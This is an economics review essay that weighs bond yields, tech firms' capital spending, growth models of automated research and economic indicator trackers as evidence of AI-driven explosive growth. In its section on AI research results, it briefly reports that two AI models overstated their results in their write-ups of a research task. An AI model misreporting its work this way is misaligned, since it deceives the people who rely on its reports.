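*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using long-term real rates to forecast the arrival of AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year. With a θ of one, investors who expected such growth would demand a real rate of about 31 percent. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, since people who may not be alive to spend their savings have less reason to save. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point. A high rate could therefore reflect fear of extinction instead of expected growth.

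In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

This reading requires that expected growth moves interest rates. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative link, but most used short-term rates or estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so the yield is already a real rate. They also calculated real rates for 89 countries from ordinary bonds and professional inflation forecasts, and subtracted an estimate of default risk where they could. Countries where forecasters expected faster growth had higher ten-year real rates, and rates rose when growth forecasts did. Unexpected news about valuable patents, which should raise expected growth, also raised rates.

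This evidence is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size. Common estimates of θ run from 0.5 to 5, so a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent could add 4 to 40 percentage points to the real rate. The comparisons of real rates with later growth also contain few independent observations. American inflation-protected yields start in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, which leaves four starting years for a 20-year comparison, all covering nearly the same two decades. None of these data include growth near 30 percent.

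### How bond yields respond to AI news

A more direct test is to see how yields change when investors learn something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, last revised July 2026) examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

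To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent. A second test, which allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, gave weaker results of 8 and 15 percent.

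Andrews and Farboodi split the releases by whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus then expected general AI sooner or later than before. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward and did not change significantly around the other 13. The investment firm PIMCO also found that long-dated real yields tended to fall around 43 AI release days since January 2023.

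Taken literally, the savings formula with a θ of two implies that a fall of about 0.1 points in the rate means the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or almost 1.5 points over all 30, which would be a strange thing for investors to believe. The fall could also mean that each release made investors less worried about extinction, or less hopeful about a world of unlimited plenty.

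Andrews and Farboodi doubt the formula's assumptions and discuss other explanations. People who buy safe bonds may expect faster growth but still save more because they expect AI to take their jobs while its profits go to others. AI may also enrich households that save most of what they gain. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear response to the releases.

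Andrews and Farboodi's sample is small, and dropping two or three dates can make some of their results statistically insignificant. Their method measures responses to news, so it cannot show how much growth investors expect. But their findings raise a serious problem for reading real rates as a growth forecast. The link Chow and colleagues found comes from ordinary growth, which most people share in. If AI's gains went to a few people, good news about AI could lower yields, and low yields would then be poor evidence against a new growth mode.

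### What technology firms' spending implies

Companies reveal their expectations when they spend. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked how much more productive AI would have to become for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even on their spending. The five firms' capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. It is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The total for 2024 to 2027 would be $2,452 billion.

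They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out, so the firms began with $620 billion of capital. In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity is multiplied by *x*, the firms have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock *x*-fold, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. In billions of dollars,

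155 + 620(x − 1) + 465x = 2,452

which gives an *x* of about 2.7. The result does not hinge on the 2027 estimate. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, *x* would be about 2.4.

AI made up about 3 percent of output before the jump, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP, a one-time gain that amounts to a technology boom. The higher growth figures in the paper come from further jumps of the same size, whose likelihood cannot be inferred from the capital spending. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump in 2029 and again in 2030, because that probability represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

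| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | GDP added by AI | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the odds of another jump from the stock market. A share's expected return is roughly its dividend yield plus the expected growth of its dividends. American shares yielded 1.06 percent in May 2026, and Wachter and Wachter take the required return to be about 8 percent after inflation, so dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly chance of another jump would produce that growth in the AI sector. The whole economy's growth would approach 7 percent a year only once AI made up nearly all of it. If no further jumps occur by 2030, the model's average path adds about 30 percent to GDP by 2050, or roughly 1 percent a year.

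The stock market is an unreliable basis for this step. Firms also return cash by buying back their own shares, and if dividends and buybacks together yielded 3 percent, the implied growth of total payouts would be 5 percent instead of 7. Share prices may also be high for reasons other than growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote to a Federal Reserve economist's specification, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. In that model, a 1 percent yearly chance of such a loss roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends.

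Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the firms could be wrong, as telecom companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. The firms may also be overspending in a race that each hopes to win. Either would make the true jump smaller than 2.7-fold. The calculation is therefore useful for showing what managers must believe if they are not wasting money, but it is not a forecast.

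The paper also shows that a safe interest rate might reveal little about expected growth. Once AI dominates the economy in the model, the chance of further jumps adds nearly four percentage points a year to expected consumption growth. With fairly cautious investors, the safe real rate rises by only about half a point, because the growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps. If the same growth were certain, the rate would rise by nearly four points.

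### Near and distant rates

A boom also raises real rates, but only for as long as people expect it to last. The table applies the savings formula to several beliefs about growth, with an impatience of 1 percent and a θ of one. People expect 3.5 percent growth for ten years in the boom case and 10 percent growth from year six onward in the takeoff case. The last column shows the rate for years 11 to 30 implied by the difference between the two yields.

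| What investors expect | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield | Implied rate, years 11–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth throughout | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| A certain boom | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| A 10% chance of takeoff | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| A 50% chance of takeoff | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| A certain takeoff | 7.0% | 9.7% | 11.0% |

A boom that investors consider certain raises the ten-year yield far more than a 10 percent chance of takeoff does, so the ten-year yield alone is a poor way to tell the two apart. Interest rates for periods more than ten years ahead distinguish them better, because a boom that ends within ten years leaves those rates unchanged.

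Even interest rates for the distant future would rise only slightly if investors thought a growth takeoff was possible but unlikely. A bond's price reflects the average value of its fixed payment across possible futures, and that payment is worth most in futures where people stay relatively poor. Bond yields could therefore look almost normal even if investors saw a one-in-ten chance of a takeoff.

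### Real yields in 2026

The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds (TIPS) started 2026 at 1.94 percent, fell to 1.72 percent in late February (*10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*), and was 2.95 percent in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Higher expected inflation does not explain the rise. In September, Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) found that most of the increase in ordinary ten-year yields since February also appeared in TIPS.

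If AI accounted for the whole one-point rise since January, then under the formula the rise could reflect either one point of extra growth a year for a decade or a 29 percent chance of the takeoff in the table. AI probably accounts for much less. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, and see inflation and government deficits as the main causes (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). A fifth of a point would correspond to 0.2 points of extra growth a year for a decade or about a 6 percent chance of takeoff.

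The 30-year TIPS yield rose from 2.63 percent at the start of January to 2.73 percent at the end of May (*30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*), which implies that the real rate for years 11 to 30 rose only from about 3.0 to 3.1 percent. In August, an auction of 30-year TIPS produced a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest at such an auction since 2001. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the year's rise in real yields mostly to an inflation shock. Inflation can raise real yields if investors expect the central bank to keep interest rates high to fight it.

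Worry about government debt could raise even the most distant rates, so comparing maturities cannot rule it out as a cause of high yields. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues that American government borrowing is unusually large, while companies are borrowing much less, relative to their saving, than in the technology boom around 2000. In November, Brooks added in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that a sharp fall in AI shares had left long-term yields almost unchanged. That episode is weaker evidence than the borrowing figures because it lasted a week, and because yields in Andrews and Farboodi's sample also showed no clear response to disappointing AI releases.

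Robertson (2026) reported in August, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that real borrowing costs have risen across major economies, with both governments and AI companies selling more bonds. Because capital moves between countries, American yields partly reflect growth and borrowing elsewhere. The newsletter Silicon Continent warned in 2025 that Europe could face the higher interest rates of an AI boom without the growth.

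Current yields are also lower than in the last technology boom. The ten-year TIPS yield peaked at 4.40 percent in January 2000, according to Commodities Chart's *US 10-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* (2026). Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, concludes from the 1990s that a lasting productivity boom would call for higher real rates than those of August 2026. But markets can be wrong about growth. The decade after the 2000 peak brought the dot-com crash and a financial crisis instead of rapid growth.

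This signature's advantage is speed, since TIPS yields are available every business day, whereas a one-point change in productivity growth takes more than eight years to detect. But yields are volatile. The ten-year yield rose from 2.63 to 2.92 percent in ten days of November 2026, almost as much as a 10 percent chance of takeoff would add in the table (EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports the yields). Spending plans are less volatile, but companies report them quarterly and can cancel them.

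A 30-year real yield of 6 percent or more, in several countries with sound public finances and low inflation, would be hard to attribute to a technology boom. It could appear years before GDP growth changed. Yields that stayed near 3 percent would be much less informative, since investors might be wrong, might fear losing out to AI, or might expect growth too uncertain to raise the safe rate.

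## AI's share of research effort

AI's share of research effort is more direct evidence than bond yields, which reflect what investors expect from AI. Research may be the most fundamental difference between the two views. In the long run, most growth in income per person comes from new ideas, which so far people have had to find. A richer economy can buy more machines but not more people, so the number of researchers grows slowly. If AI can do research, the economy can spend its added output on more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further.

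Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, trace the idea of a feedback loop in AI research to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that "an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines". A technology boom does not require this loop. AI could make every researcher more productive, as computers did, but the supply of researchers would still limit progress.

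### Why ideas need ever more researchers

Economists describe research with an idea production function:

growth of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The number λ is at most one, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires research effort to keep rising:

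long-run growth of technology = r × growth of research effort, where r = λ/β

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2, so that r is 0.5, and research effort grows by 2 percent a year. Technology then grows by 1 percent a year. If AI tools make every researcher twice as productive, growth jumps to 2 percent. But researchers use up the easier ideas faster, so growth falls to about 1.3 percent after 35 years. Technology ends up 41 percent above its old path, but its growth eventually returns to 1 percent, so this is a technology boom even though it lasts for decades.

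Estimates of r differ greatly between fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but density grew so quickly that r was still about 5. Their estimates imply an r of about one-third for the American economy as a whole.

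### When output can buy researchers

Now suppose machines do a fraction f of research, so that a 1 percent rise in machine effort raises total research effort by f percent. People do the rest of the research and all other work. If society spends a constant share of output on machine researchers, their number grows as fast as output, which is population growth n plus technology growth g. Research effort then grows at the rate n + fg, and long-run growth becomes

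g = rn / (1 − rf)

Without automation, growth would be rn. Automation multiplies it by 1/(1 − rf).

| Returns to research (r) | 25% automated | 50% automated | 75% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times | Keeps accelerating |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 4 times | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

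The product rf measures the strength of the loop, much as Φ does in Jones and Tonetti's model. If rf reaches one, growth keeps accelerating. When r is 0.5, rf stays below one even if all research is automated, and full automation only doubles long-run growth. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research may not transform the economy by itself, while automating production would.

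An economy could be most of the way to accelerating growth before its long-run growth rate had doubled. If machines did no research at the start, doubling growth would take half the automation that acceleration requires. But research already relies on computers and equipment bought out of economic output. If that gives the feedback loop from output to research a strength of 0.3 today, doubling growth means raising it to 0.65, against a threshold of 1 for acceleration.

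### A network of technologies

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend this reasoning to several technologies at once. In their innovation network, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better AI software could help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI. This technological feedback loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output finances more research. If the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, by which they mean that it keeps accelerating.

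A stripped-down network shows how small amounts of automation can add up. Suppose a dollar buys more AI research whenever software or chips improve, and society spends more dollars on it whenever the rest of the economy grows. Each of the three technologies then contributes its own r × f, and the combined loop is strong enough for acceleration if

r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + r₃f₃ ≥ 1

Bloom and colleagues' values are 5 for chips and one-third for the rest of the economy. If the value for software is 0.8, fully automating software research gives a total of 0.8, which is too low. Also automating 5 percent of research on chips and everything else adds 0.27, nearly all of it from chips, and brings the total to 1.07.

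In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The six years start when software research is fully automated, so the result does not predict a calendar date. It also depends on returns to research, which economists can estimate only from decades when people did the research.

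### Bottlenecks in research

The formulas so far assume that machines can make up for a shortage of people. If research has weak links, as production does, the tasks that still need people limit the total. Suppose machines do a fraction f of research tasks in unlimited quantities, and all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research effort is multiplied by

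(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of the tasks raises research effort fourfold, and automating 90 percent raises it a hundredfold. If automation stopped at 90 percent and r were 0.5, technology would end up ten times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but growth would return to its old rate, so this would be a technology boom rather than a new growth mode.

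If people's remaining share of tasks halved every year, research effort would quadruple every year, and technology would eventually double every year. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. When there are bottlenecks, how fast people's remaining tasks are automated matters more than how many tasks are already automated.

Another limit would remain even if AI could do every research task. Standard growth models assume that enough researchers can speed up progress to any pace. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some steps must wait for others. A million AI researchers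 would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans.

Trammell calls the tools that let researchers work at the same time parallelization technology. A sufficiently accurate simulator of a factory is one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. What happens after full automation depends on how fast such tools improve:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result of automating research |
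|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Growth accelerates as in standard models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology | Growth still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be higher but does not accelerate indefinitely |

AIs may be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can share code, experiment records and everything they have learned. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump, but that would only postpone the limit. Research could also speed up without more researchers, for example if each AI researcher developed better judgment. Nobody has estimated how fast parallelization technology improves, so Trammell's argument weakens predictions of an explosion but doesn't rule one out.

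### Spending, tasks and results

"AI does half of the research" could mean at least three things. AI's share of research spending is the fraction of the research budget spent on AI labor. Its share of research tasks is the fraction of the work that AI completes. Its share of research results is the fraction of progress that would not have happened without it.

Suppose a project has 100 equally large tasks. People do 40 of them for $1,000 each, and AI does 60 for $50 each. AI accounts for 60 percent of the tasks but only about 7 percent of the spending. Without AI, the same $43,000 would have paid for 43 tasks done by people, so if every task matters equally, AI is responsible for 57 percent of the results. If AI only formatted charts and watched for error messages, its share of the results could be close to zero.

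The theory above needs a fourth quantity, f, which measures how much research effort rises when AI effort rises. None of the three shares measures f directly. AI's share of results comes closest, but a tool can be indispensable even when more of it wouldn't help. For example, a laboratory that would achieve little without its microscope may gain almost nothing from a second one.

### Evidence on spending

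Most of the evidence on AI's share of research spending comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for the company's own research organization. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used AI agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, compared with less than one before June.

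OpenAI's report does not give researchers' pay. If each researcher costs the company $4,000 a workday, or about $1 million a year, AI's share of combined spending on people and agents was about 13 percent for the median researcher and 64 percent at the 90th percentile. These shares value the agents' work at list prices, which probably overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run but may be a fair measure of the revenue it gives up if it could have sold the same computing to customers.

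Agent use has since increased. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that spending on agents reached as much as $23,000 a day for some OpenAI researchers by November. Emberson fitted a trend to the company's figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and at that pace the median researcher's 13 percent would become 90 percent in about six months. Spending could grow this quickly even if the agents weren't useful, so a surge in spending is weak evidence of a new growth mode.

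These shares also leave out the computing used in experiments, which is neither human nor AI labor and may be the scarcer input. In August, new security rules cut the number of chips OpenAI assigned to experiments with its strongest models by 59 percent in a week. Researchers almost immediately put most of those chips to other uses, with work on other models offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. If chips limit AI research more than researchers do, adding AI researchers will speed it up less than proportionally.

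### Evidence on tasks

Measuring AI's share of tasks requires a list of them. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are its staff's judgments, and the list covers only research on AI.

OpenAI used the same list to classify the text its agents produce. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Counting text overstates tasks that produce a lot of it, so these figures don't measure each task's true share of the work. Fewer researchers now post in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours, which also suggests that agents have taken over some of the work.

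People still guide much of the work that agents complete. In the six months before the September report, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). An average over such different tasks is little help in identifying the remaining bottleneck.

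Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Because rapid progress makes testing harder, tests may become least informative when AI's share of tasks is rising fastest.

### Evidence on results

AI does much worse when it has to produce a research result alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. These models had never seen the paper describing the method. They ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both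 models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished, open-ended research questions (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions and one training method make a very small sample. Both studies also measure what AI can do without people, so AI could fail these tests and still account for much of the progress that people make with its help.

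One measure of the pace of research that people and AI do together is the number of experiments per active experimenter. OpenAI reports that this number reached a record in August 2026, in data that start in January 2025. Researchers' use of agents had risen too, but so had the company's supply of computing, so the cause is unclear.

More experiments do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than experiment counts suggest. It would be stronger evidence if a company's models kept improving quickly even when its computing power and research staff grew more slowly.

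Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites preprints that disclose AI use as some evidence of AI's growing role in math publications. These disclosures don't show how much AI contributed, so a paper whose author used AI to check one step counts the same as one whose main theorem AI proved.

AI's share of research effort could also be much higher in mathematics than in other fields. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and computers can check many proofs, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Even if AI did all of mathematics, most of the world's research effort would therefore still be human.

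### How national accounts record research

Official statistics cannot currently measure AI's share of research effort. Most firms use their own research and never sell it, so it has no market price. Statisticians instead value it at cost, by adding up researchers' pay, materials, purchased services and wear on equipment. The total does not separate human research from the same work done by AI.

Suppose a company pays researchers $100 million a year, then replaces them with AI that makes the same discoveries for $20 million. The national accounts would show an 80 percent fall in research investment, even though the discoveries are the same. If the price index for research is based on the cost of inputs, and neither researchers nor AI have changed in price, the fall remains after adjusting for prices. GDP also drops by $80 million until the former researchers produce something else.

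If the company instead spends the full $100 million on AI and makes five times as many discoveries, the accounts show no change until those discoveries raise output somewhere in the economy. Because the recorded stock of research has not grown, statisticians would then attribute the gain to total factor productivity, the last of the main growth statistics to appear.

### Data that would close the gap

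AI companies could publish their spending on human and AI research every quarter, listing computing for experiments separately. Figures from several companies would show a change in AI's share of spending within months. OpenAI has begun to do something similar. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) compares its agent use with the cost of human labor. OpenAI also argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

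An experiment that measures f would be better still. Suppose a company doubles the AI budget of 20 of its 40 research teams, chosen at random, and keeps the number of people the same. Research effort in those teams would rise by 41 percent if f is 0.5, but by only 7 percent if f is 0.1. Even if results varied between teams with a standard deviation of 30 percent, the standard error of the comparison would be about 9 percentage points, so a single quarter's results could be enough to distinguish the two cases. The hard part would be agreeing on how to score a team's results.

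Trammell proposes a related test for the limits on working in parallel. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit changes. The test might take weeks, but results for a small language model may not apply to chip design or medicine.

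Research outside AI companies is much harder to follow. The federal government surveys American businesses about their research spending each year, and a separate line for AI labor would show whether the change had spread beyond software. If the survey for 2027 included that line, companies would answer in 2028 and the results would probably come out in 2029, the year after OpenAI's March 2028 target for having an automated AI researcher.

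## Two scoreboards and what they show in 2026

Two groups of American economists have compiled indicators like these. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates 12 aggregates by how strongly each points to explosive growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve follow a longer list of series, arranged in the order in which a general-purpose technology usually affects an economy. In July 2026 neither group saw clear signs of a broad transformation, but they were testing for different things.

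### What the Stanford lab tracks

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI indicators on June 10, including a Takeoff Tracker that it had renamed the Transformation Tracker by July. The original version was meant to detect explosive growth driven by AI. The new one is meant to detect a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster, and its main example is still an economy no longer limited by labor. The 12 indicators and the rating rules stayed the same.

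The lab keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising information capital share. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It drops the capital-output ratio because a takeoff could first raise it and later lower it. It also leaves out hidden productivity growth, for which regular estimates are hard to find, but plans to add its own measure later.

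| Indicator | Origin | Rating, July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Added by the lab | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Nordhaus | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Added by the lab | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Added by the lab | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Nordhaus | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Added by the lab | Neutral |
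| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Added by the lab | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment, share of business equipment | Nordhaus | Mild |
| Software, share of software and research capital | Nordhaus | Mild |
| Software and research, share of business capital | Nordhaus | Strong |
| Energy consumption growth | Added by the lab | Neutral |
| Electricity generation growth | Added by the lab | Mild |

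Two indicators were therefore rated as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concluded there was no decisive evidence of transformation. This conclusion is a judgment, because the lab publishes a rule for rating each indicator but none for combining the ratings.

The ratings had hardly changed since the launch. In May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. Only the rating for the real interest rate changed, although the lab still described the rate as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range. In late August the tracker still showed the July 1 ratings, and the lab had not yet published its promised working paper on the method.

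### How the lab rates an indicator

The method compares recent data with what would probably have happened if the indicator's trend had gone flat in 2010. It has five steps:

1. The lab converts each share *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can rise or fall without limit, as a growth rate can. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 percent is more than three times as large as a rise from 40 to 45 percent.
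2. It fits a straight-line trend to data from the start of the sample, typically 1997, to 2019. It also estimates how persistent departures from the trend are, because a series that is above trend in one quarter is often above it in the next.
3. It uses this fit to simulate an artificial history of the same period, then fits a new trend to the simulated data. Many repetitions show how much the estimated trend could differ by luck.
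4. For each repetition, it simulates the years after 2019. It centers them on the trend's 2010 value instead of extending the trend.
5. It compares a one-year average of the actual data with one-year averages from the simulations.

Readings at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations count as strong evidence, and those from the 80th up to the 95th count as mild. Readings at or below the 20th percentile count as contradictory, and all others are neutral. No indicator was contradictory in July.

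### Old trends count as evidence

The choice in step four matters most. Suppose an indicator has risen by half a point a year since the 1990s and was at 40 in 2010. By 2026 it is at 48, still on its old trend. If one-year averages have a standard deviation of two points around the trend, the lab's cutoffs are about 41.7 for mild evidence and 43.3 for strong. The indicator therefore rates as strong evidence, and would already have done so in 2020, when it was at 45. If the lab had extended the trend, a reading of 48 would be average.

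Both strong ratings seem to have come about this way. In its notes, the lab describes each indicator as continuing its historical upward trend. Labor's share of income started falling around 2001, and software and research have been a growing part of the capital stock for decades.

The lab chose this rule so that a persistent trend would count, which is defensible. Kaldor's facts include a constant labor share, so a long drift away from it is a departure from normal growth. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes off after decades of gradual change, with no sudden break for a test to detect. But a trend that began 20 years before ChatGPT cannot show that AI has started a new growth mode, and it could easily continue through a technology boom.

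The same rule is harder to meet for an indicator with a falling trend. Suppose a second indicator was also at 40 in 2010 but had been falling by half a point a year. On that trend it would be at 32 in 2026, so a recovery to 36 would be a clear break from the trend. The lab would still rate it as contradictory evidence, because 36 is two standard deviations below 40.

Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 before recovering, and real interest rates fell for much of the sample period. The mild ratings for these two indicators are therefore better evidence of a recent change than the two strong ratings are.

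The ratings for information capital are also out of date by the time the lab publishes them. They use BEA's annual capital-stock figures, so the July 2026 ratings left out everything companies installed after 2024, including most of the data-center buildout.

### How many ratings chance would produce

If every trend had really gone flat in 2010, each indicator would still have a 20 percent chance of reaching at least the 80th percentile. On average, 2.4 of the 12 would be rated mild or strong, and another 2.4 contradictory. In fact, six are rated mild or strong. If the indicators were also independent, six or more would get those ratings only about 2 percent of the time.

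The 12 indicators are not independent. Output growth and the two productivity measures tend to move together, as do energy and electricity use, and three of the indicators describe the makeup of the same capital stock. As an extreme case, suppose the indicators formed four groups of three, and those in the same group always had the same rating. The average number of mild or strong ratings would still be 2.4, but the chance of at least six would rise to 18 percent.

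The old trends matter here too. Without the two indicators rated strong, four of the remaining ten are rated mild. Four or more of ten would reach that rating by chance about 12 percent of the time, even if all ten were independent.

False alarms are probably more likely than the cutoffs imply. Estimates based on only about 20 years of data tend to understate how persistent a series is. Suppose an indicator carries over 90 percent of each year's departure from trend into the next year, but the estimate is 80 percent. The simulated range would then be too narrow by more than a quarter, and the chance of a strong rating by luck would be about 12 percent instead of 5. The lab's third step allows for uncertainty in the estimates but does not correct this bias.

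Even a count far higher than chance would produce would show only that the economy had changed since 2010. The pandemic, the inflation that followed and rising government debt have also changed it.

### A boom would also score well

The tracker measures how unusual the data would be if nothing had changed. To tell a new growth mode from a technology boom, economists would also need to know how likely the same data are in a boom, and the lab does not estimate that. All six indicators rated mild or strong could easily rise in a boom, which brings more computers and software, more demand for electricity and somewhat higher interest rates. Capital's share was rising anyway.

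*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand from data centers has raised the prices of memory chips and other equipment, and that software prices have risen too, by enough in total to boost headline inflation. Inflation can temporarily raise both capital's share of income and real yields, so the buildout could push up these two indicators by itself.

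Labor productivity is a useful test of the lab's rules because its noise is known. A one-year average has a standard error of about 1.45 points. Growth would have to be about 1.2 points above its 2010 trend value to count as mild evidence and 2.4 points above to count as strong evidence, or slightly more once the lab allows for uncertainty in the trend.

If the boom of 1995 to 2004, which raised productivity growth by about 1.5 points, happened again, this indicator would usually show mild evidence of a takeoff from the first full year. In roughly one year in four, noise would raise the rating to strong. In a takeoff where growth rose by half a point every year, the indicator would probably take about three years to reach mild and more than five to reach strong. So for the first few years, it would show stronger evidence of a takeoff during an ordinary boom than during an actual takeoff.

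The lab could check how serious this problem is by applying its rules to the 1990s, with trends fitted to data that end in 1994. If most indicators had reached a rating of mild or strong by 1999, similar ratings in the late 2020s would be weak evidence for a new growth mode. The test would have to leave out real interest rates, because the United States issued no inflation-protected bonds until 1997.

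The categories also stop at the 95th percentile. Capital's share of income was already rated "strong" in May, so its rating would not change if the share rose from under half to 80 percent. A reader would have to look at the underlying chart to see the difference.

### The Federal Reserve's three stages

In their July 2026 note, Soto and colleagues start from the history of general-purpose technologies. In their sequence, the technology first gets better and cheaper, then investment and adoption follow, and finally productivity and jobs change. They attach a spreadsheet of public data on each stage so that others can update it.

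| Stage | Main series | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | Length of tasks AI can do, chip costs, Korean export prices for chips | Capabilities improving fast |
| Investment and adoption | Technology companies' capital spending, data-center construction, computer investment, American chip production, share of firms using AI | Investment booming, adoption rising but often shallow |
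| Productivity and jobs | Productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI; unemployment and participation by age; layoffs and job openings | Some effects in a few groups, no broad change |

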